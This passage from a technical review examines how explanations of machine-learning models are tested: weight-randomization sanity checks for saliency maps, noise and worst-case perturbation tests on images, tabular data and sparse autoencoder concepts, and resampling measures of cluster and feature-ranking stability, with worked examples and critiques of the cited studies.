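Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM fail. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backprop map looked virtually the same when every weight was random. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any model. The outlines can look like a sensible explanation because a classifier should usually base its prediction on the object.

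Integrated Gradients and gradient × input have mixed results because they multiply gradients by pixel values. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 10. With gradients of 2, −1, 1 and 3, the scores are 0, 0, 5 and 30. With unrelated gradients of 1, 2, −1 and −2, the scores are 0, 0, −5 and −20. Both sets of scores rank the pixels in the same order if we ignore the signs, but in opposite orders if we keep them. A person comparing the brightness of the two maps would see the same object in both.

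*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests. On images, every method it tried that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified gave different output when the model's weights were randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate objects in images.

### Criticism of the randomization tests

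A map can stay the same for reasons other than a faulty method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the results. A picture of a handwritten digit is blank except for the digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The maps for the trained and random networks would then be similar even if the attribution method described both networks accurately.

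Yona and Greenfeld revised the weight test by using tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photos for a random network. Guided Backprop therefore passed the revised test, and they concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

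Their results show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned, but the evidence is mainly example maps from a few specially designed tasks. Its maps are still unreliable for the X-ray network, where a user could not have told a trained model from a random one by looking at them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object that the weight test gives noisy maps good scores. The score improves as the maps before and after randomization become less similar, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as possible. A program that ignored the model and printed random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well. A tester could detect the random program by running it twice on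 the same model, but this wouldn't detect noisy gradients, which are the same each time.

They also point out that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its trained lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so an accurate map should give the lake a low score before and after randomization. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the original outputs, so an accurate explanation should also stay partly the same.

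This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when only some layers are random. It doesn't account for Guided Backprop's failure on the X-rays, where no trained layers were left.

Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a different test, which blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Blurring also creates unnatural images, so this result doesn't settle which method is most accurate. Binder and colleagues also report that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

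An untrained encoder could serve as a similar control for TGT. Shifting one group by the difference between two groups' means aligns their means under any linear mapping, even a random one. TGT could therefore score well on a random mapping, so high correctness would not be evidence that the encoder had learned anything.

Researchers still use the weight test, sometimes to support stronger conclusions than it allows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between an image classifier's maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Flipping every map from left to right would leave the correlation between the trained and random maps unchanged, even though almost every score would be on the wrong pixel.

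## Tests that perturb the input with noise, recording faults or worst-case changes

Perturbation tests check whether an explanation stays the same when it should, unlike the tests with random weights and labels, which look for an expected change. The tester changes an input slightly, keeps the model fixed, and compares the explanations before and after the change. Most published perturbation tests examine feature attributions, but the design would also suit a method like TGT. A tester could add noise to every cell's gene activity, keep the encoder and the groups fixed, and compare the shifts found with and without the noise.

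### Choices in designing the test

A natural perturbation imitates a change that occurs in ordinary use, such as sensor noise or image compression. Routine processing can also count. *XIME3D* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) evaluates explanations of CT scans under different pre-processing steps. Studies that start from processed data overlook these steps.

In a worst-case test, a computer searches among sufficiently small changes to the input for the one that alters the explanation most. Such changes matter partly because someone could use them to mislead an auditor about what a model relies on. The search may miss the most damaging change, so a good result is weaker evidence of stability than the term "worst-case" suggests.

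The tester also has to limit the size of the change. In images, the usual limit applies to each pixel separately, but thousands of tiny changes can add up. If a model's output depends on a weighted sum of its features and each feature can change by at most ε, the sum can change by up to ε times the total of the absolute weights. That is 10ε for 100 features of weight 0.1 and 100ε for 10,000 features of weight 0.01, although the squared weights add up to 1 in both cases. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this argument to explain why they found explanations of small images more stable than explanations of large ones.

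If a perturbation changes the model's prediction, the explanation should usually change too. Many testers therefore keep only the perturbed inputs that the model puts in the same class as the original. This condition is fairly loose, because the model's confidence can drop from 99% to 51% while the predicted class stays the same.

Realistic perturbations matter most for tabular data, where features constrain one another. Adding noise to height and weight separately can produce an adult who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output, and the explanation of that output, may be arbitrary.

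### Four measures of difference

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of scores. It is 0 for identical lists and has no fixed upper limit.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the scores and compares only the order of the features. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are n features without ties, then:

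rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order, and close to 0 for unrelated orders.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay among the top k. It ignores the order within the top k and everything below it.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, give the formula:

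SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μ is a mean, σ² is a variance, σ_ab is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 for identical images, though many researchers cut off the negative values. In practice, software calculates it in small windows across the image and averages the results. If a window is blank in both images, its SSIM is 1, so attribution maps with large blank areas tend to score well.

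These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a model has five features, and the explanation of the original input is (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01). The table compares it with two possible explanations of a perturbed input, with SSIM computed over the whole list using c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009.

| Explanation after the perturbation | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | SSIM |
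|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) | 0.045 | 0 | 50% | 0.998 |
| (0.45, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01, 0.005) | 0.45 | 1 | 100% | 0.64 |

The upper explanation is almost unchanged when measured by Euclidean distance or SSIM, because only the tiny scores moved. Its rank correlation is zero, because that measure counts a swap between two negligible features as much as a swap between two important ones. In the lower explanation, every score halved but the order stayed the same, so the rank correlation is perfect while Euclidean distance and SSIM show a large change.

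An analyst who reads only the most important feature would see no difference in either case, but the halving would matter to someone comparing the strength of an effect between two patients. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each explanation by the sum of its scores before comparing them, so a uniform halving would not change their test results.

### Early worst-case tests

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced worst-case tests for explanations of neural networks. They tested how much an explanation could change while the image looked the same to a person and kept its predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photos, a small image classifier and three attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT scores a feature by comparing the activity of the network's units with their activity on a reference input.

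The baseline test moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 of its 255 brightness levels. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before the change were still in the top 1,000 afterward. The worst-case changes altered the attributions considerably more, though Integrated Gradients was more robust than the other two methods.

The 30% overlap is probably less serious than it sounds. These images have roughly 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated explanations would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. If importance shifts from one pixel to the next, the top-1,000 overlap falls, but a person looking at the map would see the same region highlighted.

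They ran a similar test on influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring the training examples that affected it. After a worst-case change of up to 8 brightness levels, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Random noise of about the same size left the rank correlation at 0.8, so most of the change here came from the worst-case search rather than from noise in general.

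### Natural and worst-case noise in medical images

In medicine, an unstable explanation could direct a doctor to the wrong part of a scan. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) compared ten attribution methods on three datasets: photos of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and scans of the retina. They trained four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on each dataset. Convolutional networks analyze an image by combining small local patterns, while vision transformers divide it into patches and use attention to combine information from them. All eight networks were between 91% and 95% accurate on clean images.

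The researchers applied three natural corruptions to every test image: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, which gives an image a grainy look. In the worst-case condition, they took 100 images for each method and searched for changes that would reduce the importance of the pixels originally ranked highest. No pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels, and the predicted class had to stay the same. They kept only positive scores, so their comparison ignores pixels that count against the prediction.

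They measured the differences with SSIM, Euclidean distance and a new measure of spatial agreement. The new measure averages each pixel's score with those of its eight neighbours, then rescales each map so that its scores add up to 1. It then subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1, so identical maps score 1 and maps that do not overlap score 0.

The averaging is meant to give partial credit when importance moves to a nearby pixel. Suppose each map has a single bright pixel, and the perturbation moves it one place to the right. The agreement would be 0 without averaging, but averaging turns the bright pixels into 3 × 3 blocks that share six of their nine pixels, which raises the agreement to 0.67. A move of two pixels gives 0.33, and a move of three gives 0. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the measure gives partial credit only for very short movements.

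Unrelated maps can also get high scores. If each map highlights a random half of the pixels, averaging turns both into a nearly uniform grey, and their agreement is about 0.96. Real attribution maps are more uneven, so chance agreement would be lower, but a high score may still partly reflect how spread out a map is.

The next table gives the results for the four convolutional networks. Each figure is the average of the published scores over networks and datasets. For natural noise, the average also covers the three corruptions. Higher is better for agreement and SSIM, and lower is better for distance. GradCAM++ and FinerCAM are refinements of GradCAM.

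| Method | Worst case: agreement | Worst case: SSIM | Worst case: distance | Natural: agreement | Natural: SSIM | Natural: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 6.3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.61 | 0.43 | 64.3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 32.3 |
| GradCAM | 0.51 | 0.47 | 62.9 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 36.6 |
| FinerCAM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 63.0 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 36.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.55 | 10.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 10.5 |
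| Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.48 | 12.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.32 | 15.0 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 15.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.62 | 0.43 | 12.8 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 13.4 |

SmoothGrad was best on all three measures in the worst case, although other methods beat it for some individual networks. Under natural noise, no method was best overall. GradCAM++ had the best spatial agreement and matched SmoothGrad on SSIM, but its Euclidean distance was almost five times SmoothGrad's. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether spatial or pixel-by-pixel stability matters more.

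The ranking was clearer in the worst case mainly because the three GradCAM methods did much worse there, while the other five scored about the same under both kinds of noise. GradCAM scores the cells of a coarse grid, which is 7 × 7 in a network like ResNet50, and enlarges the result to cover the whole image. Natural noise isn't aimed at the explanation, so many of its effects on a large cell probably cancel out. A worst-case search can push the scores of the important cells in the same direction, and the resulting damage was large enough to show up in all three measures.

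The GradCAM maps were robust to natural noise, so the ranking depended on what was measured. Euclidean distance penalises broad maps because it grows with the number of pixels that change. If 1,000 pixel scores each change by 0.5, the distance is about 16, but if only 50 do, it is about 3.5. Spatial agreement avoids this by rescaling each map, and it favours smooth maps.

Repetto and colleagues kept the predicted class fixed in the worst-case test but did not exclude naturally corrupted images whose predicted class changed. On the skin lesions, speckle noise lowered the accuracy of the convolutional networks from over 90% to between 72% and 75%. Some explanations must therefore have changed along with the prediction, which isn't a fault. Lowering the contrast barely affected accuracy on these images, and the GradCAM maps were much more stable with lower contrast than with speckle noise.

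Another reason SmoothGrad's scores are difficult to interpret is that it averages over random noisy copies of the image, so two runs on the same clean image can give different maps. For ResNet50 on skin lesions, its SSIM was 0.62 in the worst case, 0.62 with lower contrast, and 0.61 with compression or speckle noise. Four such different perturbations are unlikely to do the same amount of damage. More likely, most of the difference between maps came from SmoothGrad's own noise and the perturbations added very little, in which case SmoothGrad may be even more stable than its scores suggest. Comparing two runs on the same clean images would settle this, but Repetto and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

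On the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the published scores for DeepLIFT and gradient × input are identical for every natural corruption on every dataset. The DeepLIFT software may have defaulted to ordinary gradients for this network, in which case the comparison counts one method twice.

Repetto and colleagues tested two methods for vision transformers. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules, including rules for attention. LibraGrad, which they combined with GradCAM++, corrects how gradients flow back through a transformer.

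| Method | Worst case: agreement | Worst case: SSIM | Worst case: distance | Natural: agreement | Natural: SSIM | Natural: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.82 | 0.85 | 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 8.0 |
| LibraGrad | 0.62 | 0.44 | 75.0 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 44.6 |

The results are similar to those for convolutional networks. AttnLRP was better on every measure under worst-case changes, while LibraGrad, which produces GradCAM-style maps, had better spatial agreement under natural noise.

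AttnLRP's explanations changed less under the worst-case perturbations than under natural noise, so larger changes were possible than the worst-case test produced. The test limited perturbations to 2 brightness levels, which is much stricter than any limit on JPEG compression or speckle noise, and the search may also have worked poorly against this method. The worst-case scores are therefore useful for comparing methods under the same small limit, but stability in a hospital could be lower.

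These results can't show whether explanations are more stable for transformers than for convolutional networks, because the two kinds of network were tested with different attribution methods. Pesce and colleagues used the same three methods on one network of each kind, and their perturbations changed the explanations more for the vision transformer, at least for ordinary photos.

### Keeping the perturbed points near the data

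Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, designed a test for tabular data that keeps perturbed points close to real ones. They divide part of the data into clusters of about ten points and choose a central member of each, called a medoid. To perturb a point, they pick a medoid from a nearby cluster and move the point a small part of the way towards it. If a customer is 40 and the medoid is 60, a 5% move gives an age of 41. Categories such as occupation can't move part of the way, so each has a small chance of switching to the medoid's value.

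Numerical features therefore change together in a plausible direction. A switched category can still clash with the rest of the record, but the method is much less likely than independent noise to create an impossible customer.

The test makes 100 perturbed copies of each point and discards any that the model puts in a different class. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the explanations of the remaining copies. The paper states that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative because rank correlations can be negative.

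Vascotto and colleagues also combine the explanations from three methods: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method on which AttnLRP builds. Averaging the scores can hide an important feature, since scores of 2, 2 and −4 average to 0. The researchers therefore rank the features by absolute score within each method and take a weighted average of the ranks. They also apply a small penalty to features whose scores differ in sign between methods.

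An explanation that combines the three methods is no more stable than the most stable of them, and its stability usually falls between theirs. Vascotto and colleagues describe the combined explanation as a cautious compromise.

A point's score may be high by luck, so they also predict it from the scores of the point's nearest neighbours in another part of the data. They call a point robust if both the actual and predicted scores are at least 0.80, uncertain if only the actual score is, and non-robust if the actual score is below 0.80. On a census dataset used to predict income, 63.4% of the points were robust, 7.1% uncertain and 29.5% non-robust.

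These shares depend heavily on how the explanations are combined. On a white wine dataset, 7.5% of the points were robust with the combined ranks, compared with 56.5% with the simple average. On a mushroom dataset, no points were robust with either approach, although the network classified every mushroom correctly. An accurate prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation, but a threshold of 0.80 was probably also too strict for these data.

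Nobody knows the true robustness of these explanations, so Vascotto and colleagues checked it indirectly. They trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset, expecting the networks to disagree more often about points with unstable explanations. The table shows how often at least one network predicted a different class. It combines the robust and uncertain points, and omits the mushroom dataset because the networks never disagreed on it.

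| Dataset | Disagreement when the score is at least 0.80 | Disagreement when the score is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Census income | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Bank marketing | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Ocean regions | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| White wine | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Beans | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Breast cancer | 8.1% | 7.7% |

The expected difference is large in the home-equity loan and census income data, but absent in the bean and breast cancer data. The breast cancer result is weak evidence because it compares only 3 of 37 patients with 1 of 13.

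They repeated the check across all possible thresholds by measuring the probability that a point on which the networks agree has a higher score than one on which they disagree. Guessing would give 0.5. With perturbed points kept near the data and combined ranks, this probability ranged from 0.48 for white wine to 0.73 for breast cancer. Ordinary random noise did worse on most datasets but better on the census data, at 0.83 compared with 0.70. Realistic perturbations are easier to justify, but this check gives only mixed evidence that they produce a more useful score.

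The check also measures something slightly different from the stability of explanations. Networks tend to give different outputs for points near the border between two classes, where explanations are often unstable too. A low score could therefore be a good warning that a case is hard to classify, but weak evidence of whether its explanation is correct.

### Whether to blame the method or the network

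A low robustness score can mean that an attribution method is unstable, or that the network behaves differently at two nearby inputs. For the model whose output is x², moving the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the gradient by 0.2, but it also raises the output, and the gradient is correct at both points. A test that compares only the explanations would still give the gradient a lower robustness score for this change.

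Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that most existing scores make this mistake. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when the noise added to each pixel was at most 0.05, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. The copies looked similar to a person, but the network evidently did not process them similarly.

They therefore define similarity partly by the network's output. If F(x) is the network's score for the predicted class before it converts scores to probabilities, then an input x′ is similar to x when:

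|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

The constants δ and ρ limit how far the output and the input can move, respectively. The new robustness score is the average Euclidean distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of similar inputs, so lower is better. The similar inputs come from an image generator trained separately for each image.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the new score on handwritten digits, small photos and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one good network and one poor one (94.5% and 76.5% accurate on the X-rays). An older sensitivity score ranked the attribution methods differently on the two networks. For small photos, it placed Integrated Gradients last on the good network but fourth on the poor one. The new score gave the same ranking for both networks on every dataset, which they take as evidence that it measures the method rather than the network.

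The objection to existing scores is sound, but the new score only partly addresses it. The chosen δ is deliberately large, and is 5 in the examples. In a model with two classes, a drop of 5 in one class's score can lower its probability from 99.3% to 50%. Two inputs can therefore count as similar when the network is almost certain about one and undecided about the other. The formula for training the generator also appears to contain a mistake, since it penalises images whose class score has fallen by less than δ and ignores those whose class score has fallen by more.

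A stricter limit would not separate the effects of the method from those of the network either. In the earlier example where the output is the larger of two features, two very close inputs can have exactly the same output but different gradients, both correct. The new score would still count this difference against the gradient, although it comes from a kink in the network.

A consistent ranking may still be wrong. Euclidean distance depends on the size of the scores, so a method that always gives small numbers will look robust on any network unless the tester puts all the methods on a common scale. Some methods may also really be more stable on well-trained networks, in which case a good measure should rank methods differently on those networks.

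The older measures also have a practical use. A doctor who sees two nearly identical scans with very different explanations can't rely on the explanations, whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. Ghorbani and colleagues made this distinction in their original paper, writing that the maps correctly describe the network's sensitivity at each input and that the fragility is in the network. On this view, an older score fairly measures the network and the method together, and is misleading only when used to rank methods. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in a medical imaging journal, goes further and proposes robustness as a stand-in for an explanation's value to doctors. That would need support from doctors' own judgements, since a stable explanation can still be wrong.

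It is also unclear how closely the stability of explanations follows the stability of predictions. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to keep their predictions correct under worst-case changes to the input. Stronger training raised accuracy under such changes from 0% to 34.9%. They then made small changes to an image to move its explanation towards that of an unrelated image. These changes closed about 40% of the gap between the two explanations for the ordinary network and 38% for the most resistant one. Making the predictions much more stable hardly affected how easily the explanations moved, which is some evidence that the older scores measure more than the network's resistance to wrong predictions.

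Testers could avoid much of the dispute by reporting how much the network's output changed alongside each change in explanation. Readers could then see whether the explanation changed while the output stayed the same.

In Kiourti and colleagues' results, SmoothGrad, which did well on the medical images, was the second most robust method by the new score but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity here is the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of pixels and the drop in output when the tester blanks them out. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had higher fidelity and lower robustness. As in the steel-furnace test, part of this difference may come from what the methods measure, since SmoothGrad estimates sensitivity while the fidelity test favors methods that estimate contribution. The smoothing itself probably also reduces accuracy somewhat.

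### Concepts inside a language model

Researchers can also apply perturbation tests to explanations of what a language model represents internally. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label these items, called latents, with concepts such as "legal documents" or "sadness", and use the list of active latents to explain what the model is representing.

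Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token (a word or part of a word) of a text at a time. They used three open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and measured the top-k overlap between the most active latents before and after each change. In the worst case, changing a single token reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%. When they targeted one strongly active latent instead of the whole top-k list, they could switch it off about 90% of the time.

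The worst-case token can be one that no ordinary writer would use, so they also tested natural changes. They had another language model make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap was between 66% and 73%, so about 30% of the latents changed although the meaning stayed nearly the same.

The synonyms did not switch off any of the strongly active latents that Li and colleagues tracked individually, so the changes were probably concentrated among weaker latents near the cut-off between active and inactive. Such changes could have misled a program that uses the whole list of concepts, though a person who reads only the few strongest would have noticed little.

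To find out whether the fault lay in the autoencoder or the language model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect one broad concept in the language model's activity, such as whether a request was harmful. The worst-case changes raised the share of texts in which the classifier missed the concept by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the language model's representation stayed largely intact and that the autoencoder's description of it was fragile.

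This is reasonable evidence that the broad topic survived, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model's activity stayed the same. Some of the texts were headlines of only five to ten tokens, where one new token is a substantial change that an accurate list of concepts should reflect. Li and colleagues assume that texts differing by few tokens have similar meanings, but replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one token and reverses the opinion. This objection applies less to the synonym test. Comparing how much the language model's activity and the autoencoder's latents each changed would show more directly where the instability arises.

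## Tests that resample the data or retrain the model

Resampling and retraining tests measure how much an explanation changes when nobody has modified or corrupted the data. A tester needs this baseline to judge the effect of noise or a planted change. Plumb and colleagues did not have one for their retrained explanations.

A tester can separate the effect of training from the effect of the sample by retraining several times on the same data, then repeating this on different samples of cells. Suppose runs on the same data share nine of their ten highest-ranked genes on average, while runs on different samples share six. Of the four genes that differ between samples, training alone accounts for one, and the choice of cells accounts for most of the other three.

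### Resampling and matching clusters

Levine and Domany proposed an early version of the test for clusters in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*. The tester draws many samples from the dataset, clusters each one with the same settings, matches the new clusters to the original ones, and compares the groupings, then their explanations. A subsample contains a fixed share of the points, such as 70%, each at most once. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset, but the tester draws its points with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

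Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, points out that a subsample can be too small to preserve the clusters, while subsamples that contain nearly every point will all give almost the same result. Two subsamples of 70% share only about half of the dataset (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the tester compares the groupings on the shared points or assigns each missing point to the nearest cluster centre.

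Clusters from different runs need to be matched before they are compared, because their numbers are arbitrary. Suppose one run divides six cells into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another divides them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. If {a, b, c} and {c, d, e, f} are both numbered 1, five of the six cells appear to have changed clusters. After swapping the numbers in the second run, only c has changed. The minimal matching distance is the smallest share of points that change clusters under any renumbering, which is 1/6 here.

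Matching clusters incorrectly between samples can make a stable explanation look unstable. Suppose three clusters have centres at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 5), where the coordinates are the activity of genes A and B. The explanation for the difference between clusters 1 and 2 is the shift from one centre to the other, (4, 0). A new sample gives almost the same centres in a different order: (0.1, 0), (0, 5.1) and (4.1, 0.1). The shift from cluster 1 to cluster 2 is now (−0.1, 5.1), so gene B seems to have replaced gene A. Matching the old cluster 2 to the new cluster 3 instead gives a shift of (4.0, 0.1), which is nearly the original explanation.

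Matching clusters by the points they share is safer than matching them by their explanations. Matching by explanation selects the pairs whose explanations agree best, which makes the explanations look more stable than they are.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching between two sets of clusters without trying every possible renumbering, of which there are 40,320 for eight clusters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used it to compare five training runs of a sparse autoencoder with 15 latents. On average, 93% of the latents in one run matched a latent in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Earlier work on large autoencoders found only about 30%, so the result may not carry over to autoencoders with thousands of latents.

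An average over all clusters can hide an unstable one. Hennig's *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007) notes that one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters, so it scores each original cluster separately by its Jaccard similarity to the most similar new cluster. Jaccard similarity is the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. In the example with six cells, {a, b, c} and {a, b} have a similarity of 2/3, and {d, e, f} and {c, d, e, f} have a similarity of 3/4.

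*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R Documentation page for Hennig's software, recommends averaging each cluster's similarity score over 100 bootstrap samples. A stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. Between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a real pattern, but it is doubtful which points belong to it. Analysts should not trust a cluster that averages below 0.6. If a new run merges two clusters of equal size, each has a similarity of only 0.5 to the merged cluster, so the software counts both as dissolved.

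### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by looking at pairs of points, so the cluster numbers don't matter. It counts the pairs that both groupings put together and corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

Here S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. If one grouping puts P pairs together, the other puts Q pairs together, and there are N pairs in total, then E = PQ/N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (P + Q)/2. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score about 0.

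The six cells form 15 pairs. The first grouping puts 6 pairs together, three in each cluster. The second puts 7 together, one in {a, b} and six in {c, d, e, f}. Four pairs are together in both: ab, de, df and ef. Therefore:

E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8

M = (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree. Four pairs are together in both groupings and another six are apart in both, so the index is 10/15 ≈ 0.67. This is much higher than the adjusted index because it doesn't correct for chance. The adjusted index falls quickly as points move. For two large clusters of equal size, a score of 0.5 means only about 15% of the points have changed clusters.

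A high adjusted Rand index does not guarantee a stable explanation. In the earlier example with x₁ and its near-copy x₄, retraining could switch the explanation from one feature to the other while every point stayed in its group.

### A large study of stability

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured the stability of explanations in more than 250,000 runs on tabular data. They report using 25 datasets in the main text but 33 in the appendix. The datasets range from 71 samples with 4,088 genetic features to more than 52,000 blog posts with 280 features. They asked whether one method gives similar results on different samples, whether different methods agree on the same sample, and whether more accurate models have more stable explanations.

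For feature importance, they used 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained on 70% of the data, and ranked the features. The methods included linear models, decision trees, random forests, attribution methods for neural networks such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, Shapley values, and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled. They combined the scores of individual predictions into one ranking per model, so the study doesn't measure how stable the explanation of a single prediction is.

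They tested clustering on 14 datasets, using methods such as k-means, hierarchical clustering and spectral clustering, which groups points by their connections to similar points. They gave each algorithm the true number of clusters, drew 50 subsamples that each contained 70% of the data, and calculated the adjusted Rand index on the points that each pair of subsamples shared. To test dimensionality reduction, they used PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, autoencoders and other methods to reduce each point to two numbers, then clustered the reduced data. They also repeated the unsupervised tests with random noise added to the data.

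They compared feature rankings by average overlap. At each depth d from 1 to 10, they calculated the share of the top d features that two rankings had in common, then averaged the ten shares. For example, the three-feature rankings (age, income, debt) and (income, age, debt) have an overlap of 0 at depth 1 and 1 at depths 2 and 3, so their average overlap is 0.67.

| Task | One method on different samples | Different methods on the same sample |
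|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, classification | Often low, but ranges from below 0.3 to above 0.9 on one dataset | Mostly 0.2–0.3 |
| Feature importance, regression | Higher than in classification; about 0.9 for most methods on wine data | Higher than in classification |
| Clustering | Much higher overall, but varies between datasets | Mostly around 0.5 |
| Clustering after dimensionality reduction | Inconsistent; lowest for random projections | Mostly around 0.5 |

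The table is weak evidence that clusters are more stable than feature rankings, because the scores for feature importance are average overlaps and the others are adjusted Rand indices. Average overlap also has no correction for chance, so two random rankings would score about 0.42 with 13 features and about 0.0004 with 13,244. The wine and bike rental data used for regression have only 13 features each, which probably explains part of regression's advantage.

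Random forests and permutation importance based on them gave the most stable rankings on average, although no method was best on every dataset. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the permutation method scored above 0.9 while all the others scored below 0.3. Models that made similar predictions sometimes ranked features differently. For example, two linear classifiers agreed on 92% of predictions, but their feature rankings had an overlap of only 0.34.

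Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable on average. This may be due more to the setup than to the methods. Gan and colleagues trained the classification networks for only two passes through the data, so the random starting weights may still have had a large influence. They also describe summing or averaging the scores but don't mention taking absolute values first. If they kept the signs, positive and negative contributions would largely cancel, and small random differences could determine the ranking.

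K-means++ (k-means with widely spaced starting centres) and one form of spectral clustering were the most stable clustering methods on average. Single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of points, was the least stable. Ordinary k-means and k-means++ had an agreement score of 0.81.

The results for autoencoders matter for TGT, which explains groups in an autoencoder's representation. Among the dimensionality reduction methods, autoencoders gave some of the least stable clusters but the most stable sets of nearest neighbours. Points may keep the same neighbours while the clustering algorithm draws different boundaries. The two results may also differ because the neighbour test added a little noise, while the cluster test drew new subsamples.

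### Predictive accuracy and stability

Liu and Udell's *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* had earlier examined how a model's accuracy affects the quality of its explanations. Gan and colleagues tested whether accuracy was related to stability, both across methods on the same dataset and across datasets with the same method. Within a dataset, most fitted lines were nearly flat. After correction for multiple tests, only two classification datasets and two regression datasets had a significant slope. In one of these four, the slope was due to a group of neural network methods that scored almost zero on both accuracy and stability. No single method had a significant slope across datasets.

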